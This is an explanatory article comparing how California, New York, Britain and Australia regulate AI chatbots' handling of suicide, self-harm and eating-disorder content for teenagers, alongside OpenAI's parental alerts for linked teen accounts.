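Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's can receive alerts when the child may be at risk of self-harm, and OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). These alerts can connect a teenager with a person even if she doesn't seek help herself. But both the parent and the teenager have to opt in, and a teenager who fears her parents' reaction may ask a chatbot that won't tell them.

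### What the law requires

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates *companion chatbots*, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies may not let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service (LegiScan's *CA SB243*). Companies must publish its details and, from July 2027, report to the state every year (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025)).

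The duty applies to what the chatbot produces, with no exception for content the user could find elsewhere. The law treats the company as the operator of a new kind of product that needs a safety procedure, not as a search engine or a publisher. New York had already passed similar rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

SB 243's suicide protocol protects adults and minors alike, and it doesn't cover drugs, stunts or violence against others. The extra duties for minors are mostly to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind users to take breaks and prevent sexual content. They apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor. Whether an age estimate counts as knowledge could become important, because a company that never tried to find out users' ages could have fewer duties than one that did.

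Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates search engines and services where users share content. It requires search services to minimise the risk that children encounter material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or gives instructions for them. It also gives them duties on material about dangerous stunts, harmful substances and violence. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that a chatbot counts as a search service if it searches several websites or databases. Such a chatbot has to meet much the same standard as Google, and neither is excused because another site carries the material.

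Most of the Act, as Parliament passed it, did not apply to a chatbot that answers only from its model and doesn't let users share content with each other. The same dangerous answer could come under different rules depending on whether the software had looked something up first, which makes little sense from a child's point of view. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties alone would not cover every dangerous answer, because writing an extreme diet, unlike encouraging suicide, generally isn't a crime in Britain.

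Australia has separate industry codes for search engines and for services that include AI chatbots. The search code, in force since December 2025, relies mainly on filtering results for young account holders and showing sources of help when people search for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The code covering chatbots, which followed in March 2026, goes further. It requires companies to keep minors from sexual conversations and from material that promotes self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages where a service can produce such material. A chatbot in Australia may therefore have to refuse a 15-year-old something that a search engine can still list below a helpline number.
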